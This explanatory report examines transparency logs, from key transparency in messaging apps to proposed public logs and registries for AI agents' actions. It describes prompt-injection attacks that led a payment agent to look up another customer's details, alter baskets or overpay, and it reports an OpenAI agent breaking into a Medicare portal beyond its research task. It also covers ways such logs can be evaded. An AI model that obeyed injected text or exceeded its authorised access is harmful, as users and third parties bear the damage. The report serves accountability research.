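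The Parakeet paper estimates that WhatsApp would need to process about 120 updates a second. In a test with witnesses on four continents, Parakeet handled about 800 a second with a delay of less than 3.5 seconds. The choice of database seems to matter. In a separate test with MySQL, adding 100,000 users to a directory of 500,000 took about 19 minutes, or 88 users a second. Most of that time went on writing to the database.

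Malvai and colleagues also proposed a way to delete old entries, partly because users may have a legal right to have their data erased. Immediate deletion could let a provider pass off an old key as current. Suppose Alice has used her tenth key for years. The provider could delete that key and the stale mark on her ninth, give Bob the ninth key, and restore the deleted entries before her phone next checked. Parakeet therefore first marks entries for deletion and removes them later. Alice's phone has to come online between the two steps to check the marks, and auditors reject the deletion of any entry that is too recent.

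### Services that use key transparency

Messaging companies took years to adopt these designs. *Automatic Detection of Fake Key Attacks in Secure Messaging* (2022) noted that the companies had not yet implemented public ledgers of keys or auditing.

WhatsApp introduced key transparency in 2023. Its software follows SEEMless, with additions from Parakeet, according to WhatsApp's white paper. The app can check a contact's key against the directory automatically, and users can still compare codes by hand. In September 2024, Cloudflare announced that it would audit the directory. Cloudflare's program checks that updates are consecutive and that each has a unique top hash, then signs the result. Anyone can repeat these checks through a public interface, as Cloudflare's *Key Transparency Auditor* explains. Meta has since added a similar system to Messenger (*Key Transparency Comes to Messenger*).

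Signal launched its version of key transparency in August 2026. *How Trail of Bits helps verify the integrity of your Signal chats* (Hess, 2026) explains that the app periodically checks that every key listed for the user's account belongs to the user's own devices. The user must first turn the feature on in the advanced privacy settings. To check a contact, the user opens the contact's safety number and taps "Verify automatically". This works only if Signal has the contact's phone number, so it often fails in chats that began with a username. Signal, Cloudflare and the security company Trail of Bits each run an auditor, and the app requires signatures from all three. Trail of Bits wrote its own auditing program and is not paid to run it.

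Apple's Contact Key Verification for iMessage alerts users when it detects a problem, but only in conversations where everyone has turned the feature on, according to Apple's *If you get an alert from iMessage Contact Key Verification*. Proton, an encrypted email provider, promises to warn users whenever its server returns a false key for an address. By contrast, Google's *Android System Key Verifier* still has users scan each other's QR codes.

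These services have no common standard yet. The IETF's KEYTRANS working group is still discussing a draft, *Key Transparency Protocol*, which McMillion and Linker (2026) updated on 2 November. A companion document on the general architecture, *Key Transparency Architecture*, is further along. By April 2026, the group had agreed on it and was waiting for the summary that precedes the next stage of review, according to the IETF's *Key Transparency (keytrans)*. McMillion (2026) revised the document in June.

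### Why a phone can monitor its own entry

Alice's phone can detect a false key without asking her because it created the real one, whereas a company that monitors certificates has to keep a list of the ones it ordered. A messaging app can include the check for every user, and the check needs only a small proof instead of a copy of the whole log, so nobody has to run or fund a public monitoring service.

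The check is less automatic for people with several devices. If Alice installs the app on a laptop and logs in with a password, her phone detects a new key that it did not create. The phone then has to prompt her to confirm that the key is hers, unless the app requires one of her existing devices to sign each new key. Melara and colleagues point out that users would then have to pair devices by hand, which many find difficult.

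Making the feature optional also weakens it. If Alice never turns on the check, a false key for her can stay in the directory, and Bob's app will accept it. The provider's server receives the check requests, so a dishonest provider could probably tell which users never send them.

### Checking a directory without reading it

An auditor can verify a directory like Parakeet's without learning who is in it. The auditor sees hashes, entry positions that don't identify users, and the number and timing of new entries. This is enough to check that the provider has not altered or removed old entries. It does not reveal names, phone numbers or keys, so the auditor cannot tell whether a new entry comes from a new phone or an attack. Certificate Transparency logs, by comparison, reveal the names of companies' servers to anyone who reads them.

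The disadvantage of a private directory is that outsiders can't search it for suspicious entries, the way Ayer did to find Symantec's test certificates. Only Alice's devices can recognise a false key for Alice. A log of AI agents' actions that hid its entries in this way would depend on each customer to check their own entries.

Some information still leaks. Anyone who knows Alice's username can look her up, although the provider can limit the number of requests. If Bob's entry is near hers in the tree, someone who knows both positions can tell from Bob's proofs that Alice's entry has changed. The provider also learns who looks up whom. Melara and colleagues suggested sending lookups through other providers to hide this.

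### Split views

A dishonest provider could show Alice a directory with her real key and show Bob a directory with a false one for her. In CONIKS, providers would audit one another, and each user's app would ask several auditors, chosen at random, which checkpoint they had seen. The provider's best strategy is to show each version to half of the auditors. If Alice's and Bob's apps each ask *k* honest auditors, the chance that both miss the attack is (1/4)^*k*, or about 0.1 per cent for five auditors each. If half of the auditors collude with the provider, the five-auditor figure rises to about 5.6 per cent.

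These figures assume a large pool of auditors, but services today rely on very few. WhatsApp and Cloudflare could together create a lasting split view. At Signal, all three auditors would have to take part, and one of them is Signal itself. Cloudflare audits both services, so an intruder there would weaken both.

Signal's app accepts a new checkpoint if all three auditors have signed an earlier part of the same history within the past seven days. As Hess acknowledges, a malicious server could therefore maintain a split view for up to a week before users saw warnings, which is enough time to read many messages.

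### Lost phones

If Alice loses her phone, she loses the private key on it and can't use that key to approve a new one. The provider then has to accept other evidence, such as a password. Melara and colleagues call this the default policy. It also lets a dishonest provider add a false key and claim that Alice asked for it. Her other devices can warn her about the key, but she can't prove that she didn't request it.

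Under a strict key-change policy, Alice's old key must sign the new one, and her contacts' apps reject any change without this signature. The provider then can't replace her key on its own, but if she loses all her devices, she loses her username for good. Most people would probably find this unacceptable.

Key transparency does not protect against account takeover. A thief who persuades the provider that they are Alice can register a new key, and the directory will show everyone that same key. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* warns users that the feature does not prevent account compromise or confirm anyone's real identity.

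### After an alert

Users can rarely tell from an alert what has happened. Apple lists service outages, faulty devices and sophisticated attackers among the possible causes. If Signal's app finds an unexpected key, it shows that automatic verification is "currently unavailable for your device". The same message can appear for harmless reasons, such as an outage, and Signal's help page says that a missing verification status does not indicate a compromised chat. A user under attack could therefore easily ignore the warning.

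After an alert, users can stop messaging the contact and compare codes in person or over a secure call. Apple also advises people who think their account is compromised to change their password, remove unknown devices and ask contacts to verify them again. Key transparency was meant to replace the chore of comparing codes, which people now need to do only when something seems wrong.

But they have little power over the provider. Browser makers could punish Symantec because they controlled the software that accepted its certificates. A messaging company usually writes the app that checks its own directory, so no outside body can remove it from a list of trusted providers. The company could also send one user a version of the app that skips the check, though a public log of the app's releases could expose this.

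The strength of the evidence depends on the attack. Two conflicting checkpoints signed by the provider prove a split view to anyone. Melara and colleagues suggested that apps send such checkpoints to every auditor they can reach, but left the details of the reporting system to future work. A false key that the provider shows to everyone is harder to prove, because others have only the user's claim and the provider's denial to judge by. Complaints from many users would be more convincing than one, but a provider that attacked only a few people might never draw that many.

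Auditors can apply some pressure by refusing to sign. If any one of Signal's three auditors refused, every app with the feature turned on would start showing warnings within a week. But an auditor would refuse only if it found a fault in the directory's history, and a false key that the provider had added in the normal way would not count as a fault.

Otherwise, the main deterrent is the provider's reputation. Melara and colleagues assume that providers do not want to attack their users publicly, and they acknowledge that CONIKS cannot deter a provider that is willing to do so. They suggest that a provider might resist a government order by arguing that obeying would create public evidence and damage its business, but legal experts disagree on whether this argument would work.

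## Which agent actions an outsider could recognise as wrong

A reader of a public log can recognise a wrong entry only by comparing it with something else, such as the key that a user's phone created or the certificates that a domain owner ordered. AI agents take many more kinds of action, and for some of these actions nobody has a suitable record to compare the entry with.

### A test for wrong entries

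Monitors find mis-issued certificates by comparing them with the domain owner's records or with the written rules. Kent (2018), in *Attack and Threat Model for Certificate Transparency*, calls certificates that conflict with the owner's records "bogus" and those that break the rules "erroneous". *Review of draft-ietf-trans-threat-analysis-15*, a message to the IETF's mailing list, objected that this division made the issue less clear. The two kinds overlap, since a CA that fails to check who controls a domain usually breaks a written rule as well.

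The same two comparisons could serve as a test for agents' actions. A log entry is checkably wrong if someone can compare it with a known authorisation or a written rule and find a conflict that others can confirm. This test extrapolates from certificates and is not part of a published standard. Enforcement also requires someone with a reason to look and some power over the offender.

The table applies the test to six kinds of record. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, and a tool call is an agent's request to another program, such as to send an email. A verdict is mechanical if a program can reach it by fixed steps, and a judgement if competent people could read the same records and disagree. The assessments are inferred from how certificates and payment protocols work, not measured.

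| Record | What to compare it with, and who holds that | What the entry must disclose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity credential | The principal's own list of its agents and their keys | Agent, public key, issuer and principal | Mechanical for the principal |
| Delegation of authority | The delegator's own authority, held by whoever granted it | Both parties, limits, expiry date and the earlier grant | Mechanical for amounts and dates, a judgement for a loosely worded task |
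| Signed promise to another party | The agent's authority, held by the principal, and its other promises, held by their recipients | Signer, terms and dates | Mechanical if the terms are in standard fields, otherwise a judgement |
| Payment order | The spending limit, held by the principal and the payment companies | Amount, currency, payee, date and the authorisation used | Mechanical |
| Tool call | The list of permitted calls, held by the agent's operator | Tool, inputs and the user concerned | Mechanical for a forbidden call, a judgement for an unwise one |
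| Claim to have followed a safety policy | The policy's text and evidence of what the developer did, both usually held by the developer | Policy version, required steps and evidence for each | Mostly a judgement |

Identity credentials are the closest to certificates. A company that finds a credential for an agent it never authorised is in the same position as Google when it found the google.com precertificate. An outsider can check the issuer's signature but not whether the company wanted the credential. The same problem arises in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025 for purchases by agents. In one of its authorisation models, whoever verifies a purchase relies on the issuer of the user's credential to ensure that the user consented.

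A delegation is wrong if it grants more than the delegator has. If an agent with $500 to spend authorises a helper agent to spend $800, anyone with both records can see the fault. If it authorises two helpers to spend $300 each, only someone who has both grants and adds them up can see it. Limits can also weaken or change as agents and tools pass an instruction along, according to a draft submitted to the IETF. For example, an agent might turn "under $500" into "reasonably priced", which no program can enforce. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not cover delegation between shopping agents.

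Some tool calls are easy to check. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested a shopping agent from AP2's sample code with product descriptions written by a dishonest merchant. In one attack, the merchant told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods, and the agent obeyed in 90 per cent of trials with the default Gemini model. A short program could score these trials because it only had to check whether the agent had asked for the details of anyone other than its user. A program that judged whether an agent should have deleted a file would be much harder to write, because the call is the same whether or not the user wanted the file deleted. The inputs to tool calls also often contain private data, which operators would be reluctant to publish.

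A developer might log a claim that it ran every test its safety policy requires before releasing a model. If it also logged the test reports, anyone could check that they predate the release. Someone would still have to judge whether the tests were thorough enough. An outside audit would help only if readers knew what it covered, which they did not with CrossCert's audit. A claim never to have broken the policy is even harder to check, because a logged breach would disprove it but a log with no breaches would not prove that none had happened.

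### An order above the limit

Suppose the bookshop lets an agent spend up to $500 on stock. In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a signed authorisation is called a mandate. An open mandate sets limits for an agent that will act while the user is away, and a closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. The check would work as follows:

1. The owner approves an open payment mandate on a screen controlled by ordinary code, not by a language model. The mandate sets a maximum of 50,000 US cents and contains the agent's public key.
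2. The agent signs a closed mandate for 70,000 US cents, which includes a hash of the open one.
3. A checker verifies both signatures, and confirms that the agent's key and the hash match the open mandate.
4. The checker compares the currencies and then the amounts. Since 70,000 is more than 50,000, the order breaks the limit.

Anyone who holds both records gets the same result. Mandates are also better evidence than domain owners usually have. A domain owner who complains about a certificate may have only its own records of what it ordered, and Kent notes that a dishonest CA can reply that this proof is inadequate. The bookshop, by contrast, could produce a limit that it signed before the purchase. The hash shows which limit applied, which matters if the bookshop later signed another mandate for $800.

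AP2 requires the company that supplies the payment details to make this check before releasing them, so the order should fail before any money moves. A public log would be useful if the company skipped the check.

Even this simple comparison needs exact rules. AP2's documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50. A program that read the bookshop's limit of 50,000 cents as 50,000 dollars would accept the $700 order.

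The check becomes harder if the agent places two orders of $350. Each is below the maximum, so if the owner meant $500 as a total, the mandate also needs what AP2 calls a budget constraint. The checker then adds each new order to what the agent has already spent under that mandate. The second order brings the total to $700 and fails, but only if the checker knows about the first. A log would therefore have to include every order and identify its mandate.

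Privacy limits who could make these checks. Under AP2, the merchant receives the mandate for the goods and the payment companies receive the mandate for the payment. The agent should show each party only the details it needs. If a public log contained both mandates in full, the bookshop's competitors could see its suppliers and spending limits. The log could instead hide the details behind hashes, as key directories do, but then only people who already had the originals could check the order.

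### Two exclusive promises

Suppose a publisher's agent promises a bookshop exclusive supply of a new book in its town from January to June 2027, then promises a rival shop in the same town exclusive supply of the same book from April to December. Both promises have valid signatures and each looks proper to the shop that receives it, but they conflict from April to June.

A monitor could find the conflict by grouping logged promises by signer and comparing the product, area and dates. It would miss the conflict if either promise was missing from the log, if the log held only hashes of the terms, or if the agent signed with two keys that nobody could link to the same publisher.

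Even when the terms are readable, a program may not be able to tell whether a promise was broken. If one promise uses the term "sole stockist" and the other "preferred local partner", people could disagree about whether they conflict. The bookshop might also have released the publisher from its promise in March, so the log would need a record of that too. A program could at most report that two promises overlap, and someone would then have to find out whether the publisher had broken either of them.

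AP2 has a similar problem with agents that use one open mandate to approve several purchases. Its rules forbid an agent from signing a second purchase unless it has a receipt rejecting the first. The agent might disobey, so payment companies may also refuse overlapping purchases, which they can do when both pass through them. The two shops have no such intermediary, so a shared log would have to take its place.

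The terms might not need to be readable by everyone. In principle, a log could give each exclusive right a hidden position, as key directories do for users. Before signing, the rival shop could then ask for proof that the position was empty. This would work only if both promises described the right in exactly the same way, because different descriptions would be given different positions.

### The case for wider mandates

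Supporters think signed mandates can make many of an agent's actions checkable. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that AP2's chain of mandates directly shows whether the user authorised a purchase and whether the request is authentic.

New types of checkable limit can also be added to AP2. Whoever adds one must define its fields and the exact procedure for evaluating it. Ordinary code must run that procedure, even at a company that otherwise handles its messages with a language model. The existing types cover merchants, products, payment methods, single and total amounts, dates and how often the agent may buy. In one of AP2's examples, a mandate requires one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with red shoes and socks passes, but one with red shoes, blue shoes and no socks fails.

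Other projects take a similar approach. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes that a program on a blockchain compare the item, quantity, price, seller and expiry date with a mandate, and refuse any payment outside it. Under Mastercard's draft standard, *Verifiable Intent* (2026), the user signs limits that are valid for one to 30 days, and the agent's signature on a purchase is valid for about five minutes. Mastercard has published the specification and a first version of the software for anyone to use. A draft submitted to the IETF would add limits that depend on outside conditions, such as whether a venue is open or an account has enough money.

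The best evidence for this view comes from a second attack that Louck and colleagues tried. They used a product description containing instructions for the agent to alter the basket, for example by adding a product or raising a price. The attack succeeded in 56 per cent of trials, and the altered baskets still had valid signatures. The researchers then had the agent's software save each product and price when it displayed them, so that a program could compare the final basket with the saved list. In their tests, this comparison blocked altered baskets without rejecting any legitimate ones.

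Contracts could probably be treated the same way. If shops required standard fields for the product, area and dates of an exclusive promise, the publisher's conflict would be almost as easy to find as the $700 order. This is an inference from payment mandates, which have little practical history. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) built their own test system for *Beyond the Mandate* because they could find no complete public deployment of AP2.

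More exact mandates also leave the agent less to decide. Mastercard's draft treats brand, colour and size as descriptions, which no program enforces. AP2 can enforce them if the mandate lists exact product numbers, and the number in one of its examples includes a women's shoe size. But to list those numbers, the owner must already have done most of the work of choosing what to buy.

### The case from context and intent

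The opposing view is that an agent can do harm while every record of its actions looks correct. In a third attack by Louck and colleagues, the product description contained a false statement rather than an instruction. One example was that the cheaper of two suitable products had been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. The attack succeeded in 23.3 per cent of trials with the older default Gemini model and 73.3 per cent with its successor. It worked at least some of the time on all 17 Google models tested, but in only 1.2 per cent of trials on a model from another company.

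The resulting basket matched the products and prices that the merchant had displayed, so the comparison that stopped the second attack revealed no mismatch. Louck and colleagues point out that the mandates contain no evidence about whether a price was fair. Even scoring these trials was difficult, because an agent that rejects the expensive product may still mention its name. Instead of simply searching for the name, the researchers used a more elaborate program to score the answers and checked its results by hand.

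The proposed remedy is for the agent to ask the user before choosing the more expensive of two matching products, unless the user has already set a budget. The bookshop's agent could therefore spend $450 on something available for $200, and the order would pass every check against the $500 limit.

The mandate itself may also be wrong. Under AP2, the shopping agent drafts the mandate and the user approves it. A misled agent could propose a higher limit or an extra merchant, and a busy user might not notice. The signed mandate would then be a poor standard for judging later purchases. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated the information behind it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) also warns that AP2 enforces cryptographic correctness but cannot guarantee that the information used to write a mandate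 is trustworthy.

Some mandates contain no limits. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present left the list of limits empty, and no purchase can violate an empty list. The only safeguard is then the user's check of the final basket.

AP2's designers accept much of this criticism. Their documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, the use of text such as a product description to manipulate an agent. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on limits to cap the damage. This is a reasonable defence for payments, because the bookshop can decide in advance how much it can afford to lose.

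A public log is less useful for recognising wrong actions that no one could list completely in advance, such as sending misleading messages. Suppose an agent sends a customer a message in which every sentence is true but the overall impression is false. A log could contain the whole message, but a reader would also need to know what the customer already believed and what the agent's principal had asked for.

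It is not known whether most harm by agents is of this kind. The studies of AP2 do not measure how often agents cause each type of harm, and Louck and colleagues refined the wording of their attacks on undefended agents, so the attacks' success rates do not show what happens in ordinary shopping. But the third attack shows that a bad purchase can pass every check on its signed records.

People may still be able to judge such cases afterwards. AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw, although both AP2 and Mastercard's draft leave dispute procedures to others. An arbitrator would probably also need the product descriptions that the agent read and its conversation with the user. Even with all this evidence, two arbitrators might disagree about whether the agent had acted wrongly.

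## Designs for public logs of agent actions and commitments

By late 2026, people could look up AI agents in public registries backed by logs, but public logs of agents' actions existed mainly as draft standards and research designs. Registries are easier to build because an entry for an agent's identity resembles a certificate. Actions are harder to log because there are far more of them, the records are mostly private, and an agent that breaks into a computer has no reason to log the break-in.

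### Agent IDs

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as one user's chat session. The company running the system would create the ID, which would contain a unique identifier and information such as safety test results or past incidents. A bank could read the ID before accepting a payment request, and an investigator could later use it to trace the agent. If an agent starts other agents, their IDs could point back to it.

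Encrypted connections and digital signatures would protect the bank against someone altering an ID in transit or forging one. To prevent someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, the company also has to tie the ID to the agent's output. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, in which services might slow down requests from agents without IDs but should still accept them. Chrome's first penalty for unlogged certificates was similarly mild.

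*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes activity logs to record an agent's actions, which an ID does not do. The company that runs an agent and the services the agent uses would each keep logs for investigators but would not publish them.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) added proposals including certificates for agents' properties, ways to enforce agents' commitments, and incident reports from the people and other agents that an agent deals with. They also asked whether companies should link groups of actions to an identity, because linking every mouse click is probably infeasible. The paper is a research agenda and does not describe a running system.

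### SCITT and its versions for agents

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is an IETF standard that extends the certificate log to signed statements of any kind. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it mainly for software suppliers, but the same steps would work for a company that runs agents:

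1. The company signs a statement that names its issuer and its subject.
2. It submits the statement to a log. If the contents are too large or sensitive, it can submit a statement about their hash instead.
3. The log's software checks the signature and applies the operator's registration policy, which sets out what the log accepts. The policy is itself an entry in the log, so auditors can repeat the checks.
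4. The software adds the statement and only then releases a receipt, which contains a signed inclusion proof.
5. Anyone who relies on the statement can verify the receipt without contacting the log.

A receipt is stronger than an SCT, which only promises inclusion. The standard appeared in June 2026, but related documents are unfinished. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists a standard interface that editors are preparing for publication and a receipt format due for discussion on 17 December.

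Several drafts apply SCITT to agents, all of them individual submissions that the IETF has not approved. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes one signed record per action, stating what the agent did, what kind of principal it acted for, and whether the controlling software allowed the action. Each record contains the hash of the previous one. Toraman's implementation does not yet produce all the fields that SCITT requires.

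According to the draft, such a record does not prove that a named person approved the exact action beforehand, that another machine carried it out, or that the action had the intended physical effect. A record of a refund, for example, shows only that the agent's operator recorded a refund. For payments, Toraman suggests also checking a public ledger.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has an independent "evidence custodian" operate the log, rather than the company that runs the agent. Before accepting a record, the custodian checks that it continues the chain of hashes, has a plausible time and leaves no gap in the sequence. This draft was due to expire on 15 October 2026. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) would add remote attestation, so that auditors have evidence of which machine and software produced a record.

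Research papers describe similar systems. *Right to History* (2026) places the recorder in the operating system, beneath the agent. *NovaFabric* (2026) signs the record of a whole session, adds an independent timestamp and keeps a separate Merkle log for each customer. Witnesses cosign the log checkpoints. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its records in a blockchain. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) would log each time an agent's identity is created, updated or revoked.

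### Registries that already list agents

GoDaddy, a domain registrar and CA, runs a registry based on the Agent Name Service (ANS), which ties each agent to a domain name. According to GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*, the owner submits the agent's details and proves control of the domain. The owner then receives two certificates, one for the server and one for the agent's identity. Once the domain's DNS records are in place, GoDaddy creates a log entry and the agent becomes active. GoDaddy also publishes a feed of entries so marketplaces can follow the log.

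The draft standard, *ANS v2* (2026), lets clients choose how much to verify, and only the strictest of its three levels includes checking the log. It also warns that an agent's code can change while its certificate stays valid. The identity certificate names a version, but that reflects a code change only if the owner registers it. GoDaddy both registers the agents and runs the log, so outsiders would need independent witnesses to rule out a split view.

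ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, has no central registrar. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe it as the first trust system for agents that anyone can join without permission. It has three registries:

- The identity registry holds a token for each agent, which points to a file describing the agent and how to reach it.
- The reputation registry holds ratings from 0 to 100, which anyone can submit.
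- The validation registry is for evidence that an agent did its work properly. It was still in development according to Lehmann (2026), in *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)*.

The identity and reputation registries have been running since January 2026. Lehmann reports 1.17 million registered services in total, while *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a forum post from May, counts about 200,000 agents on at least 23 blockchains. The post's author has an agent with a separate identity and reputation on each of three blockchains, and nothing on those blockchains proves that the identities belong to the same agent. An owner could use this gap to escape a bad reputation.

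The ratings are weak evidence too. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* suggests tying ratings to verifiable interactions to reduce noise, but raises the concern that this would leave fewer genuine participants.

### Which parts carry over from certificate logs

| Part | Certificate logs | Logs of agents' actions | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle tree and proofs | Expose removed or altered entries | Same | Unchanged |
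| Witnesses | Cosign checkpoints without reading entries | Same | Unchanged |
| Entry | A public certificate in a standard format | Many kinds of record, often private | Needs standard fields and a way to hide details |
| Submitter | Usually a CA that browsers trust | Any company or person running an agent | Needs identity checks and limits on junk |
| Log operator | Often independent of the CA, with at least two per certificate | Independent of the agent's operator, with one agreed log for exclusive promises | Needs new rules |
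| Monitor | Anyone, but especially the domain's owner | Principals and the parties their agents deal with | Needs controlled access to records |
| Party that refuses unlogged statements | Browsers | Payment companies, marketplaces or the recipient of a promise | Missing for many actions |
| Sanction | Browser makers stop trusting the CA | Loss of access, contract penalties or fines | No general equivalent |

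Witnesses can also be used for logs of agent actions because they never read the entries, but they cannot make a log's operator accountable for more than it signed. Treitz points out that a signed certificate timestamp (SCT) covers only the certificate's contents, so nobody can hold the operator liable for the chain of certificate authorities behind the certificate. Likewise, the operator of a log of hashes would be accountable for the hashes but not for preserving the records that were hashed.

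Submitters would need more checking than CAs do. An agent log could require a credential from a recognised certifier, just as certificate logs accept only certificates from recognised CAs. Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers may do no useful work. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often skipped the checks it claimed to make, and one study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than others. Someone would therefore have to supervise the certifiers, as browser makers supervise CAs.

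### Actions that never reach the log

The party receiving an agent's promise can require it to be logged. If a publisher's agent offers a bookshop exclusive supply of a book, the shop can refuse the offer unless it comes with a receipt from the log. A payment company can likewise refuse an order that has no receipt. But if two shops' agents agree to fix prices, neither side will ask for a receipt, because both want to keep the agreement hidden.

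Chaining the records together exposes only some omissions. Toraman acknowledges that nobody can detect deletions from the end of a chain. If an agent has taken 500 actions, its operator can present the records of the first 480 as a complete and valid chain. The operator could regularly log a count of the records so far, which would expose the later removal of any counted record. The counts would not expose an action that nobody recorded, or an agent running under a different key.

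Records kept by the other party can help reveal missing entries. Toraman's companion draft defines how to compute a single value from an approval and the attempt to carry it out, so that two companies can match their records of the same action. If the bookshop has a record of an order and the supplier has none, an auditor can investigate. Matching requires both parties to know that the action took place and to record it.

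### The Medicare portal breach

In an intrusion, the other party has not agreed to deal with the agent. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent sent instructions through the portal's public interface and got the server to carry them out without a password. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

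OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later.

Requiring receipts would probably not have stopped the agent. The portal was open to the public, so the agent could have posed as a person using a browser. Even if the portal had required receipts from everyone, the agent could have obtained one for an ordinary research query and then sent the malicious instructions through the same interface.

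OpenAI evidently had enough records to reconstruct the breach, but it did not discover the breach for weeks. If it had logged hashes of those records in June, it could not have altered the records later without detection, but Services Australia could not have learned of the breach from the hashes. Readable entries could have alerted the agency, but they would also have shown other attackers how to break into a server that nobody had yet repaired. A log of intrusions would therefore need restricted access or a delay before publication.

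A gateway on the agent's side, between the agent and the internet, could instead refuse any connection that it had not first recorded, much as *Right to History* puts the recorder beneath the agent. The company that runs the agent controls this gateway, so outsiders would need attestation to check that it was in use. Attestation could show that a particular machine had a recorder, but not that all the company's machines did.

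Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for an Australian regulator that could impose significant penalties on AI companies that do not rapidly report cybersecurity incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes an official recommendation to consider mandatory reporting of incidents, including misaligned behaviour, within a fixed time. A log could help enforce such a deadline. If companies had to log a hash of each internal incident report when they wrote it, a regulator could later prove that a company knew of an incident by a certain date. The regulator would still need inspectors or whistleblowers to find reports that a company had not logged.

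### A hundred billion entries a day

Suppose a billion agents each take 100 actions a day. That makes 100 billion actions, more than 800 times the daily number of certificate entries in early 2026. The table assumes that a full record takes up 900 bytes, about the same as a compressed certificate in Tuscolo, and a hash 32 bytes:

| What goes into the logs | Entries a day | Data a day |
|---|---|---|
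| Certificates, early 2026 | 120 million | About 110 gigabytes |
| A full record of every agent action | 100 billion | 90 terabytes |
| A hash of every agent action | 100 billion | 3.2 terabytes |
| One hash an hour from each of 10,000 companies | 240,000 | 7.7 megabytes |

The logs would have to accept almost 1.2 million entries a second. In its developers' fastest test, TesseraCT accepted 10,000 a second, so about 116 logs would have to run at that speed all day. A monitor that read every full record would have to download a steady 8.3 gigabits a second. Proofs would stay small, since an inclusion proof in a log of 100 billion entries needs at most 37 hashes, or about 1.2 kilobytes.

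Batching reduces the volume. Each company builds a Merkle tree of its own actions every hour and submits only the top hash. If the billion agents are divided equally among 10,000 companies, each batch covers about 417,000 actions, and the company needs at most 19 hashes to prove that a batch includes a particular action. After a year, the public log would hold 87.6 million entries, and proving that the log includes the batch would take up to 27 more hashes. The whole proof would fit in 1.5 kilobytes.

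But monitors could confirm only that no batch hash had disappeared. They could not tell whether a batch contained half a million purchases, an intrusion or nothing. The company could also delete the records and leave the hash in place. Ayer found Symantec's test certificates by searching for suspicious words, which nobody could do in a log of batch hashes.

### Showing some records and hiding the rest

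With selective disclosure, a company shows a record to someone entitled to see it and proves that the record was in a logged batch. A customer in a dispute could obtain the record of their own order without seeing anyone else's. As in a key directory, the company must add a random secret to each record before hashing it so outsiders cannot guess the contents. Emirdag's draft also includes receipts for redacted records, so a custodian can remove private details and still account for the change.

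This is useful to people who already know which record to ask for. The company can still withhold an embarrassing record and claim that it does not exist. Sorted trees, which researchers have proposed for certificate logs, could solve part of this problem. If companies sorted each batch by the domain name that an agent contacted, Services Australia could request every entry for its domain, along with proof that the company had left nothing out of that part of the batch.

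For batches of the size above, a proof that a batch had no entries for a domain would take about 1.2 kilobytes. The proofs for all 240,000 batches would total roughly 290 megabytes a day, which a government agency could easily download. This design is an extrapolation from certificate logs, but it would give the victim of an intrusion something close to the monitors that domain owners use with those logs. Companies would also have to verify who controlled a domain before disclosing its entries.

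In the Medicare case, OpenAI's batch for the morning of 19 June would have had to include the agent's requests to the portal. If OpenAI had left them out, the agency might have found a connection in its own server records that had no matching entry in the batch, provided it could trace the connection to OpenAI. Someone at the agency would still have had to notice a few strange requests among the ordinary ones.

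### Conflicting promises to different parties

The publisher's agent in the earlier example promised two shops exclusive supply of the same book for overlapping periods. A log can prevent this if both shops follow the same procedure:

1. The agent signs its promise to the bookshop, with the book, town and dates in standard fields, and submits it to the log.
2. The log adds the promise at position 5,000 and returns a receipt.
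3. The bookshop checks the publisher's earlier entries. It finds no conflict and accepts the promise.
4. The agent later submits its promise to the rival shop, which the log adds at position 5,040.
5. The rival checks the publisher's earlier entries, finds the one at 5,000 and refuses the promise.

Each shop has to check the log after its own promise has been entered. If both checked beforehand, both might find nothing and accept. The order of entries determines which promise came first.

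SCITT does not make these checks on its own. Birkholz and colleagues allow an issuer to make several statements about the same subject, because the issuer's view may change. An operator could set its log to reject conflicting promises, but the log's software would then have to read their terms. It would not have to if each exclusive right had a hidden position, like a user's in a key directory.

A dishonest log operator could still help the publisher by using a split view to hide each promise from the other shop. Both receipts would be valid, and Toraman acknowledges that someone who checks a receipt offline cannot rule out a split view. The shops can guard against one by requiring cosignatures from the same group of witnesses.

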